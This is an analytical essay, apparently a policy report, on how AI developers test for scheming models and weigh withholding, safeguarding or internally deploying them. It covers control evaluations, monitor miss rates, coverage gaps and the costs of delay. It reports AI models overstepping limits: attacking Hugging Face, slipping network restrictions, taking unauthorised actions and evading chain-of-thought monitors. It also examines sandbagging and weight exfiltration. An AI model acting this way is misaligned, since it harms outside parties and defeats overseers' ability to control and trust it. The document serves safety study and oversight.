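A test can wrongly place a harmless model above the threshold, or it can miss a model that belongs there. If the rule bars deployment above the threshold, a false alarm leads the developer to withhold a model that was safe to sell; if the rule requires safeguards instead, the developer pays for safeguards the model didn't need. When the test misses a model that can scheme, the developer releases it without the protection that either rule would have required.

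The earlier invented figures show what this means for the threshold. The possible harm is $1,000 billion, withholding the model loses $7 billion, and a model that can scheme has a 5% chance of doing so harmfully. Suppose also that safeguards cost $300 million and work 90% of the time. Let q be the developer's estimate, after all the testing, of the chance that the model can scheme. The expected loss from releasing it without safeguards is

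q × 0.05 × $1,000 billion = q × $50 billion

If the only alternative is to withhold the model, the developer should do so when the expected loss, q × $50 billion, exceeds $7 billion, which happens when q is above 14%. Safeguards would prevent 90% of that loss, or q × $45 billion, so they are worth their $300 million cost once q is above about 0.7%. The trigger for safeguards should therefore be about a twentieth of the probability that would justify withholding the model.

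A bar on its own can therefore be less strict than its supporters expect. Because each false alarm loses so much, a developer that has only a bar should set it fairly high, and every model below it is then deployed without safeguards, including one with a 10% chance of being able to scheme. A low trigger for safeguards and a higher bar for withholding avoid this. If the safeguards in the example worked only 80% of the time, withholding the model would be better than deploying it with them once q was above 67%. If they worked 90% of the time, withholding it would never be better.

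Sandbagging can change which side of the threshold a model falls on. Suppose that before testing, the developer puts q, the probability that the model can scheme, at 20%, and that 10% of models able to scheme and 80% of harmless models get a clean result. A clean result then lowers q to 3%, which is low enough to release the model under a bar but not low enough to skip the safeguards under a trigger. Now suppose that half the models able to scheme can also sandbag without detection. Their rate of clean results rises from 10% to 55% across all models able to scheme, so a clean result lowers q only to 14.7%, which is too high to release the model even under a bar.

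A developer should therefore act before a model reaches the level that worries the developer, leaving a margin for hidden ability, progress before the next test and disagreement about the results. The Gemini scores suggest roughly how wide that margin might have to be. Humans scored 76 on the missed-meeting test, and the gap between Pro and Deep Think was 47 points. To allow for another jump of that size, a developer would have had to act at a score of 29.

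Even well-informed people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a different threshold, for models that speed up AI research. METR saw a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

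Anthropic has found one way to avoid such disputes. When it released Opus 4.6, it said that judging whether a model had reached another of its AI research thresholds was "difficult and subjective". To avoid relying on that judgement, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report to that threshold's standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. A developer that is unsure whether a model has reached a threshold is much more likely to assume it has if the consequence is a report or some extra monitoring than if it is losing the product.

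A test used to trigger safeguards can therefore have a wide safety margin. A developer could reasonably require safeguards once a model passes two of the five DeepMind stealth tests, rather than waiting for the four at which Phuong and colleagues would begin to doubt their argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already passed two in 2025.

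## How much assurance tests of the safeguards can give

A developer that can no longer claim its model is unable to scheme needs safeguards that would work even if the model tried to get around them. It tests them by having people play the part of a hostile model, because it can't wait for a real one to appear.

### How a control evaluation works

In a control evaluation of the coding agent, one team sets up the safeguards the company intends to use, such as the monitor, the human reviewers and the limits on permissions. A second team does the agent's ordinary jobs in its place while trying to get harmful changes into the code. The developer counts how many of these attempts the safeguards stop in time. If the safeguards stop nearly all of them, the developer argues that they would also stop nearly all of the agent's attempts if it were scheming.

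The evaluation estimates the miss rate, the share of harmful attempts that get through. If the second team makes 300 attempts and the safeguards stop every one, the developer can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for 300 failed capability tests.

That bound holds only if the agent's attempts are no better than the team's. Suppose a tenth of its attempts are of a kind the team never thought of, and the safeguards miss half of those. The overall miss rate is then about 6%. A scheming agent that knew which kind worked better would use it every time, and the miss rate would be 50%.

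The bound also assumes that the 300 trials were independent. If the team tried ten ideas thirty times each, the evidence is closer to ten trials than to 300, and the bound on the share of ideas that would work is about 26%. A developer should therefore report both how many different approaches its testers tried and how many attempts they made.

### What has to stay true after the test

Balesni and colleagues list three assumptions behind an argument from control. The team playing the model must be better than the model at defeating the safeguards, that team and the team defending against it must both have an incentive to do their jobs properly, and the safeguards must stay effective for as long as the model is in use. The last assumption includes keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure, because anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards.

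The first assumption was probably true of the best models in early 2026, if the testers were experts. Human experts did better than the models in METR's test of subverting oversight, but that is a single test, and the gap wasn't wide. A small team working for a few weeks also can't try as many things as a model running in thousands of copies.

Testers can have an incentive not to find weaknesses, which is easy to overlook. Breaking the safeguards just before a planned launch makes a tester unpopular, so testers have a reason to stop after, say, 300 clean trials instead of continuing to look. The company could counter this by paying testers for each weakness they find, or by hiring testers whose jobs don't depend on the launch.

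The tested setting must also match the real one. If the safeguards don't cover everything the model does in deployment, a good test result can greatly overstate the protection they give. METR estimated that 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's stronger agents was eligible for monitoring in July 2026, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If a monitor with that coverage caught 99% of the harmful attempts it saw, and those attempts were spread evenly over the traffic, it would miss between 7% and 26% of all attempts. A scheming model that knew which traffic went unmonitored would do more damage. OpenAI was already expanding the system at the time, so its coverage has probably improved.

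Safeguards also change after the test. Engineers switch off a check that slows them down, or give the agent access to one more database because a customer needs it. Each change may be sensible on its own, but after enough of them nobody has tested the system that is running.

Human reviewers are part of that system too. If the monitor flags 99% of harmful changes and a reviewer recognises 90% of those, together they stop only about 89%. The reviewer probably knows during a control evaluation that attacks are coming. In ordinary use, they may see only false alarms for months before a real attack, and would probably be less alert by then.

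AI models can review the records without getting bored, but their reviews can be unreliable. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The investigators knew that something had gone badly wrong and roughly where to look, whereas a reviewer checking a model's ordinary use usually knows neither.

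### Speed and the number of copies

Even a correct miss rate can mislead, because it describes one attempt and a scheming model may make many. Suppose the safeguards miss 1% of harmful attempts, and 50 independent attempts occur before anyone can intervene. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

In the earlier invented example, safeguards had to work 86% of the time for deployment to break even. If a single success is enough to do the harm, safeguards that miss 1% of attempts prevent it only 61% of the time over 50 attempts. They reach 86% only if someone steps in within 15 attempts.

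The table gives the chance that at least one harmful attempt gets through.

| Attempts before anyone intervenes | Miss rate of 1% | Miss rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Cutting the number of attempts to a tenth helps about as much as cutting the miss rate to a tenth, and it is much easier to verify. Demonstrating a miss rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials against skilled testers without a miss. The number of attempts depends partly on how quickly staff can stop the model, which a developer can measure by timing a drill.

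The number of copies matters for the same reason. If each copy of the agent makes a harmful attempt every two hours, 100 copies make 50 attempts in an hour. A thousand copies make 50 in six minutes, which is probably less time than it takes to reach the engineer on duty.

Ideally, the first alarm would stop every copy automatically. If the attempts come one at a time, a harmful one would then get through only if the safeguards missed the first attempt, which lowers the chance from 39% to 1%. False alarms make this hard. If the copies together take a million actions a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, the company would have to shut everything down 100 times a day, and it would soon stop doing so.

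The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model may not be. The copies are likely to have the same ideas, so a gap in the safeguards that lets one attempt through may let them all through. In the extreme case, there is a 99% chance that all 50 attempts fail and a 1% chance that all 50 succeed. The average number of successes is still 0.5. This is better than independent attempts if a single success would be a catastrophe, and worse if the company could recover from one or two successes but not from 50.

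Copies that can communicate are even more dangerous, because one copy's discovery becomes available to the rest. Sharma (2026) reports in *From chatbots to hackers* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the activity against Hugging Face after exchanging messages and files. A control evaluation with a single tester would provide little evidence about a case like that.

Responses so far have been slow. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reviews the hacking incidents that AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute had disclosed by early August 2026, all of which took place during tests. Detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days in every case, and weeks or months in some.

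### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's experience with one of its internal models shows how these conditions can fail in practice. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company allowed its own staff limited, monitored use of the model. OpenAI suspended access after the model took actions that its users had not authorised. Some of the model's failures were of kinds that the tests before deployment had not captured.

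OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models had been getting worse at this as sessions grew longer. It also added a monitor that checks whole sessions, whereas many earlier controls had checked one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

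OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

People who favour deployment under safeguards can fairly claim this as a success. The company started small, found a problem that its tests had missed, stopped, and acted on it. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to combine testing with close monitoring and be able to pause.

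The replay is weak evidence, though, that the repaired safeguards work, because OpenAI built them after seeing these very cases. A good result shows that the safeguards deal with known problems, but the original trouble was that the model did things nobody had anticipated. OpenAI does say that doing better on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use, which is encouraging, but it gives no figures.

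The set was also small, and OpenAI doesn't say how small. If it contained 20 cases and the safeguards missed nothing serious in any of them, the rate of serious misses could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI also notes that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour when it was put in the same situation again. Replays without misbehaviour don't test whether the monitor would catch it, so the rate could be even higher than 14%.

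In at least one case, the model openly told its user that it was working around a restriction. The episode is therefore evidence about catching a persistent model that was not hiding, which is much easier than catching a scheming one.

OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt people less, which it says has not weakened the protection. This is reasonable, since users who face constant interruptions will learn to click "continue". But the current safeguards are no longer quite the ones tested in the replay, so someone should test them again.

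OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, a day before it acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. The attack shows that an assurance about one model in one setting gives little information about what the same company is running elsewhere. It doesn't show that the repairs had failed, because it came out of a cybersecurity test with some safeguards reduced.

### Outside evaluators

OpenAI designed the safeguards for the long-running model, chose the replay cases, judged how severe the misses were and decided to restore access. Outsiders could check such judgements if they could see enough and publish their findings.

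The terms for outside evaluators have varied considerably. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test its internal monitoring, and they found several new weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to say what was missing.

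METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and found new weaknesses there too. At both companies, one or two visitors found problems in three weeks that a serious safety team had missed. That is reason enough to be somewhat suspicious of an in-house result of "no misses in 300 trials".

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. The table shows what each will examine.

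| Organisation | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Did training encourage models to work against oversight, have they tried to, and would OpenAI be able to detect the reasoning behind it? | A team of six for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| METR | What misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) did its own tests and monitors miss? | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run |
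| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Six weeks, with selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, on terms that OpenAI has described only vaguely |

These are sensible questions and capable organisations. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can consult code, training datasets and intermediate versions of models. Goodfire is more like a specialist contractor, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some.

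The closest thing to a control evaluation would be a second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI and METR had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced the agreements. METR's proposal from October is more ambitious. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says an assessment should determine whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment will be narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed.

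Altman had promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they aren't getting it. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, first author on the 2024 paper on safety cases, has since worked at OpenAI and left. He says that in his last week there he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise.

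Mother Jones also reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the evaluators' teams. The magazine is not a neutral source, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but several of the restrictions it describes come from the evaluators' own announcements.

The rules on publication are more encouraging, at least for Apollo, which will produce two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Readers will at least know where information is missing, unlike in the summer's exercise. Transluce is more restricted.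 It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the ones that matter most.

The agreements have not yet given the public new evidence about OpenAI's safeguards, but they are a reason to expect better evidence later. METR's *Updates* page listed no report from the new agreement as of 23 November, and Apollo's team has four months to do its work.

### How far the confidence reaches

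For present models, this evidence supports moderate confidence that the leading companies' safeguards would catch careless or sustained misconduct before it became catastrophic, but it doesn't support a numerical estimate of how often they would. In the invented example, the decision depended on whether safeguards work 80% or 90% of the time. An outsider couldn't distinguish between those rates using what OpenAI has published about its long-running model, or what METR and Redwood have published about its monitoring.

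Some of that moderate confidence also comes from the models' weaknesses. METR doubted that agents in early 2026 could make a rogue deployment hard to shut down, and safeguards with gaps can be good enough against agents with such limited abilities.

Those weaknesses are fading. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade the monitors that read its chain of thought, mostly in tests where it was instructed to try, although it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors in some tests. Assurance based on reading a model's reasoning may therefore last only until the next release, which is months away at the current pace. OpenAI could easily release better models before Apollo finishes its four-month assessment.

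Testing each new model again is necessary, but it works only while the testers are better than the model. Once they aren't, the developer can't tell whether a clean result means that the safeguards are strong or that the testers weren't good enough to beat them. The developer could instruct the model itself to attack the safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. This removes the gap in ability, but a scheming model has an obvious reason to attack half-heartedly and keep its best ideas for later. A successful attack is still informative, but the developer can't rule out sandbagging when the model fails.

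Safeguards that don't depend on recognising harm are the most likely to keep working as models become more capable. A monitor has to tell a bad change from a good one, which is harder when the model is cleverer. Capping the number of copies or denying the agent access to the payment system requires no such judgement. A strong enough model may get past these limits too, so they also need testing. But a developer that expects its next model to outclass its testers should rely more heavily on these limits, and accept that an agent with fewer copies and narrower permissions will get less work done.

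## Whether keeping a model inside the company reduces the risk

A developer that won't release a model may still want to use it. Anthropic uses Model 2, the unreleased model in its August *Risk Report*, internally. On a test of how well models can stand in for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Mowshowitz. He suggests several good reasons Anthropic might have for not releasing Model 2. The company may have specialised it for internal work, may consider it too dangerous, or may worry that releasing it would speed up competitors.

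Keeping a model inside the company removes most of the risk that customers will misuse it, but a scheming model would still be working on the company's most sensitive systems.

### What each kind of use exposes

The coding agent from earlier can change the company's code, including the code that controls its own permissions. It can also use the company's computing resources, and might start unauthorised copies of itself on them. If it helps with research, it could deliberately do poor safety work or corrupt the data used to train later models. Those models could then harm customers, even though the agent itself was never sold. Worst of all, it might copy its own weights to an outside computer and run there without safeguards, where the developer could not switch it off.

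*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe. Six run through the developer's own systems. The other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments, which a model could do most easily if those organisations were using it.

Customers normally use a commercial model over the internet and never hold its weights, and an agent working on a customer's code has no access to the developer's own code. But public release means that many more copies of the model do many more tasks. It also adds a risk of misuse, since even a model with no aims of its own can help a criminal. And customers connect the model to systems that the developer has never seen. The developer can check the requests that pass through its servers, but often can't see what the agent's actions lead to.

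A company should be able to guard its own use of a model better than its customers' use, since it controls the whole system, but it doesn't always do so. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. For eleven months, until April 2026, they didn't run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Those filters guard against misuse rather than scheming, but the lapse shows that a company can easily overlook a use the public never sees.

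Outside safety testing can also finish after a company's staff are using a model widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company reported this. Another said outsiders had finished testing for scheming, situational awareness and hacking ability before broad internal deployment.

### What employees told Axios

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, that Anthropic and OpenAI were struggling to make their best models safe enough to release. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said many employees no longer believed it could be done. The companies and the wider research community were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable,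 while others wanted training to stop.

The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. They partly blamed reinforcement learning, because a model that learns from rewards also gets better at earning them by cheating. They also described the concealed reasoning mentioned earlier.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said Anthropic's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. The company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, the spokesperson added, and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

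The article gives no test data. It doesn't say how often the models misbehaved, which models they were, or how many employees it means by "many". Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and worried employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter.

Still, some of what they said is consistent with the companies' on-the-record statements. In August, Altman told a newsletter that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued at the time that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, but it sounded less sure in its November statement.

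If the sources are right, restricting a model to internal use is a questionable way to reduce the risk, because a company that can't control a model in its own tests has little reason to think its staff can use it safely. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warnings that internal testing and use also carry risks.

### The incidents of 2026

In July, unreleased OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part.

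OpenAI then let its research systems run code again in a limited way, reviewing each kind of work separately before it resumed. It now requires stronger isolation wherever it runs model-written code, and has added controls on network access. It also paused training for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on high-risk internal deployments and frontier training, and extended it to more of the work in which models use tools.

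Under the new procedures, the monitoring system should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. This allows up to an hour between detection and a pause. In the earlier example, a thousand copies of the coding agent would make 500 harmful attempts in an hour, and safeguards that miss 1% of attempts would almost certainly let at least one through.

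On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI announced these changes, a model in training got past the limits on its network access and queried an outside chatbot. This was much less serious than an attack on another company. OpenAI stopped the run, followed by the 11-day halt described earlier. The company said it would resume only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

Neither model was on sale or doing real work for OpenAI's staff. The first was being tested and the second was still in training, so a ban on public release or internal deployment would not have prevented either incident. The incidents depended on which outside systems the models could reach.

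The break-ins by Anthropic's models support the same point. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner, and Anthropic ran the models in those tests without the cyber safeguards it includes in released versions.

These cases show that a model can harm outsiders before anyone deploys it. They don't show that internal use is more dangerous than release, because nobody knows how many similar incidents customers have had. Developers searched their own records closely after July, whereas a customer whose agent misbehaves may not notice or report it. The incidents are also better evidence about containment than about scheming, since a model can break out of a test without a hidden long-term aim.

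### Anthropic's comparison of the two

Anthropic thinks misalignment is more dangerous in internal use than in external use. In its August report, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from external use is "unlikely compared with internal usage". This judgement covers known misalignment and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but not misuse.

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic expects external use to be lower in volume and more conservative than internal use. The claim about volume is plausible for the two models the report mainly covers, one of which has no outside customers. It would probably be wrong for a popular model on general sale.

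The point about conservative use is better, because customers may well give an agent less freedom than a developer's own researchers do, and even a reckless customer can't give it access to the developer's weights or training data. The table uses invented figures to show how much this could matter if customers give the model twenty times as many tasks as staff do and safeguards work less well outside the company.

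| | Internal use | External use |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 20 million |
| Harmful attempts, at 1 in 100,000 tasks | 10 | 200 |
| Attempts the safeguards miss | 1 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Chance that a missed attempt causes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected catastrophes | 0.001 | 0.0006 |

Internal use accounts for about 63% of the risk here, although nearly all the attempts happen during external use. External use would become the larger source of risk if customers gave the model more than about 33 million tasks, or if they began to trust it with work as sensitive as the developer's own, such as running a government department's computer systems. Anthropic's comparison is therefore reasonable for a particular model at a particular time, but a developer would have to repeat it as use spreads.

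The comparison also doesn't show whether internal use is safe. For that, Anthropic relies on other claims, including one that it would probably stop reversible harm from internal use before it became catastrophic. The argument has four steps. A model trying to cause such harm would probably have to try many times, many of those attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then stop the harm. If each step has a 90% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is about 66%.

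Mowshowitz doubts that the dangerous attempts would stand out from the misbehaviour Anthropic already sees and tolerates. This is a good objection, because detecting an attempt doesn't help if whoever reads the alert mistakes it for the usual overeagerness. The argument also doesn't cover a model that copies itself out of the company, since a single success would be enough. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately and argues that it would probably catch and contain that too. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing and sees no reason to presume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm.

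Anthropic considers it "likely" that it can stop harm from internal use, but only "somewhat likely" that it can stop harm from external use. Both judgements depend partly on its claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

In the earlier invented example, safeguards that worked 80% of the time left an expected loss of $10 billion, which exceeded the $7 billion benefit of release. Now suppose that 62.5% of that loss comes from internal use, as in the table. Withholding the model from customers while continuing to use it internally prevents only $3.75 billion of the loss and gives up the $7 billion benefit. On these figures, internal-only use is never the best choice. The developer would do better to release the model or, if its own use is worth less than $3 billion, to withhold it and stop using it internally too.

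Misuse can reverse that result. If release also brought an expected $5 billion of harm from criminals, withholding the model would prevent $8.75 billion of harm and be worth the $7 billion. Keeping a model internal is therefore a much more sensible precaution against misuse than against scheming.

### The choices this leaves

A developer could bar both uses and keep the model only for study. This protects its code and its later models better than any other choice, but the developer gives up everything the model could do and is still exposed to incidents like those of July and September. Stopping training, as some of Axios's sources want, would prevent those incidents too, but would leave no new model to study. Outsiders also find it hard to enforce a bar on internal use, because they can't see what a company's staff are running.

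A ban on release alone is easier to enforce, since everyone can see whether a model is on sale. But it leaves only a few companies with the most capable AI, which they can use to extend their lead. If a model speeds up its developer's research by half, the company makes 18 months' progress in a year, while competitors without such a model make 12. The company could also use it to find business opportunities or weaknesses in other people's software, and the public would have little say in this. After the Axios article, the news site The Tennessee Holler asked why firms should keep power and funding for models they consider too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

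Internal-only use also hides what AI can do. Voters and legislators mostly judge AI by the products they can try, so their understanding could fall well behind what the companies have. Hugging Face, for example, learned what OpenAI's unreleased models could do when those models targeted it.

Disclosure would help with the secrecy. Anthropic told the public about Model 2 without releasing it, and an unreleased OpenAI model has helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. But the developer chooses what to show. The public version of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview omits passages that might reveal commercially sensitive information or help people misuse the model. Anthropic gave its technical staff the full text and planned to show it to some outside reviewers. Those are fair reasons for redaction, but the public must then rely on the reviewers. Even full disclosure wouldn't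 let anyone else use the model.

Mills describes a compromise in which the best models stay inside the companies and outsiders get access through products for business, science or mathematics. This would spread some of the benefit but wouldn't do much about scheming, because the model would still be working inside the company. Customers could check a mathematical proof from such a model fairly easily, but sabotaged software is much harder to spot.

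A developer could instead allow internal use only for safety research, but that is among the worst jobs to give a scheming model. In two of Anthropic's eight routes to catastrophe, a model does this research badly, either through a general lack of effort or by sabotaging particular projects. The results might then persuade the company to trust the next model. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because research that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful, and managers could describe a lot of ordinary development as safety work.

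The developer can manage these problems by restricting the model to tasks whose results people can check and giving it no access to the systems that train or monitor other models. OpenAI already treats safety research separately for some purposes. According to Help Net Security, it moved safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first, while many other projects stayed paused.

The remaining choice is to allow both uses under safeguards. But safeguards have already failed inside the companies, where developers have the most control. Supporters can answer that the failures came during training and tests, some of them with safeguards reduced or misconfigured, and that deployed models have better protection. Anthropic made this argument about its first three break-ins, saying that its production safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. In a letter to the company, the Texas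 congressman Greg Casar called that "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withholds the logs. He is right that outsiders can't check the claim, although it may well be true.

Of the four options, blocking only external release does the least about scheming, because the model keeps its access to code, research and weights. If a developer uses a model above the threshold, it should first decide what the model may access inside the company, before broad internal use begins. Once staff depend on the model for their daily work, removing its permissions will be almost as unpopular as withdrawing a product. Published policies differ on whether they require this decision before broad internal use.

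## What each choice costs the developer

A developer that withholds a model gives up sales. One that sells the model under safeguards has to pay for the safeguards, usually releases the model later than it would without them, and may face lawsuits and investigations if they fail. Lost sales are the easiest of these costs to estimate because AI companies publish much more about their revenue than about the cost of their safeguards.

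### A two-month delay

Suppose that a new model adds $4 billion a month to its developer's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a year. After one month the model is earning money at a rate of $4 billion a year, after two months at $8 billion a year, and so on. The figure is invented. If the model is on sale for n months of its first year, it ends the year earning 4n ÷ 12 billion dollars a month. With steady growth the average is half that, so its revenue for the year, in billions, is

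½ × n × (4n ÷ 12) = n² ÷ 6

A model released at once is on sale for 12 months and brings in $24 billion. One released two months late brings in $16.7 billion. The delay takes up a sixth of the year but costs the developer $7.3 billion, almost a third of the revenue, because the developer in effect loses the last two months of sales, which bring in the most.

Most of that loss depends on the developer never catching up. If customers waited and all signed up on release day, revenue would immediately reach the level it would have reached without the delay. The developer would lose only the first two months' sales, or $0.7 billion. But if customers signed long contracts with a rival in the meantime, the loss could exceed $7.3 billion.

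Anthropic's growth offers a check on whether $4 billion a month is realistic. The company's annualised revenue, which it calls run-rate revenue, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark*. By 31 October 2026 it was about $81 billion. The whole company added an average of $7.2 billion a month, and the one model in the illustration adds a little over half of that.

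The run rate is unaudited. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds a month's subscriptions multiplied by 12, so one busy month can raise the total a lot. Revenue under standard accounting rules rose too, from $11.6 billion in the June quarter to $17.0 billion in the September quarter. That also works out at an increase of about $7.2 billion a month in annualised revenue. Companies don't normally have quarterly accounts audited either.

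OpenAI's figures are rougher. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts its run rate near $50 billion, while Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in September. Both numbers are unaudited. PYMNTS also says OpenAI's 2025 revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, which would make it about $13 billion. These figures imply that OpenAI's total run rate has grown by roughly $2 billion to $4 billion a month since the middle of 2025, so $4 billion a month from a single model looks generous. At $2 billion a month, the two-month delay would cost $3.7 billion.

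### Bills that arrive anyway

Withholding a model reduces a developer's profit by less than its revenue if the developer can avoid buying the computing that the model would have used. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the September quarter, so computing took about 59 cents of each revenue dollar. At that rate, losing $7.3 billion of revenue would leave such a developer about $3 billion worse off.

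A developer that withholds a model often still has to pay for computing capacity. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, and must pay for some of that capacity even if it goes unused, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the year from 30 September 2026, or $5.9 billion a month, which is slightly more than the company's average monthly revenue in the September quarter. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one supplier, SpaceXAI, will receive about $3.1 billion a month once it has delivered all its capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

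Anthropic told investors that slow growth could strain its liquidity and make it more likely to default under its financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so a $7 billion loss would hurt but wouldn't threaten the company. If Anthropic withholds a model, it can also use the idle computing capacity for older models or safety research.

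The cost of training the withheld model shouldn't affect the decision, because the developer has already spent that money. But a developer that expects to withhold the models it trains has less reason to spend money on the next one, which some supporters of a deployment bar would count as an advantage. Withholding a model also means the developer can't learn from its ordinary use, and that loss is hard to value.

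### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a model stays at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. A developer that holds back a leading model for two months will therefore probably release it after a rival has overtaken it.

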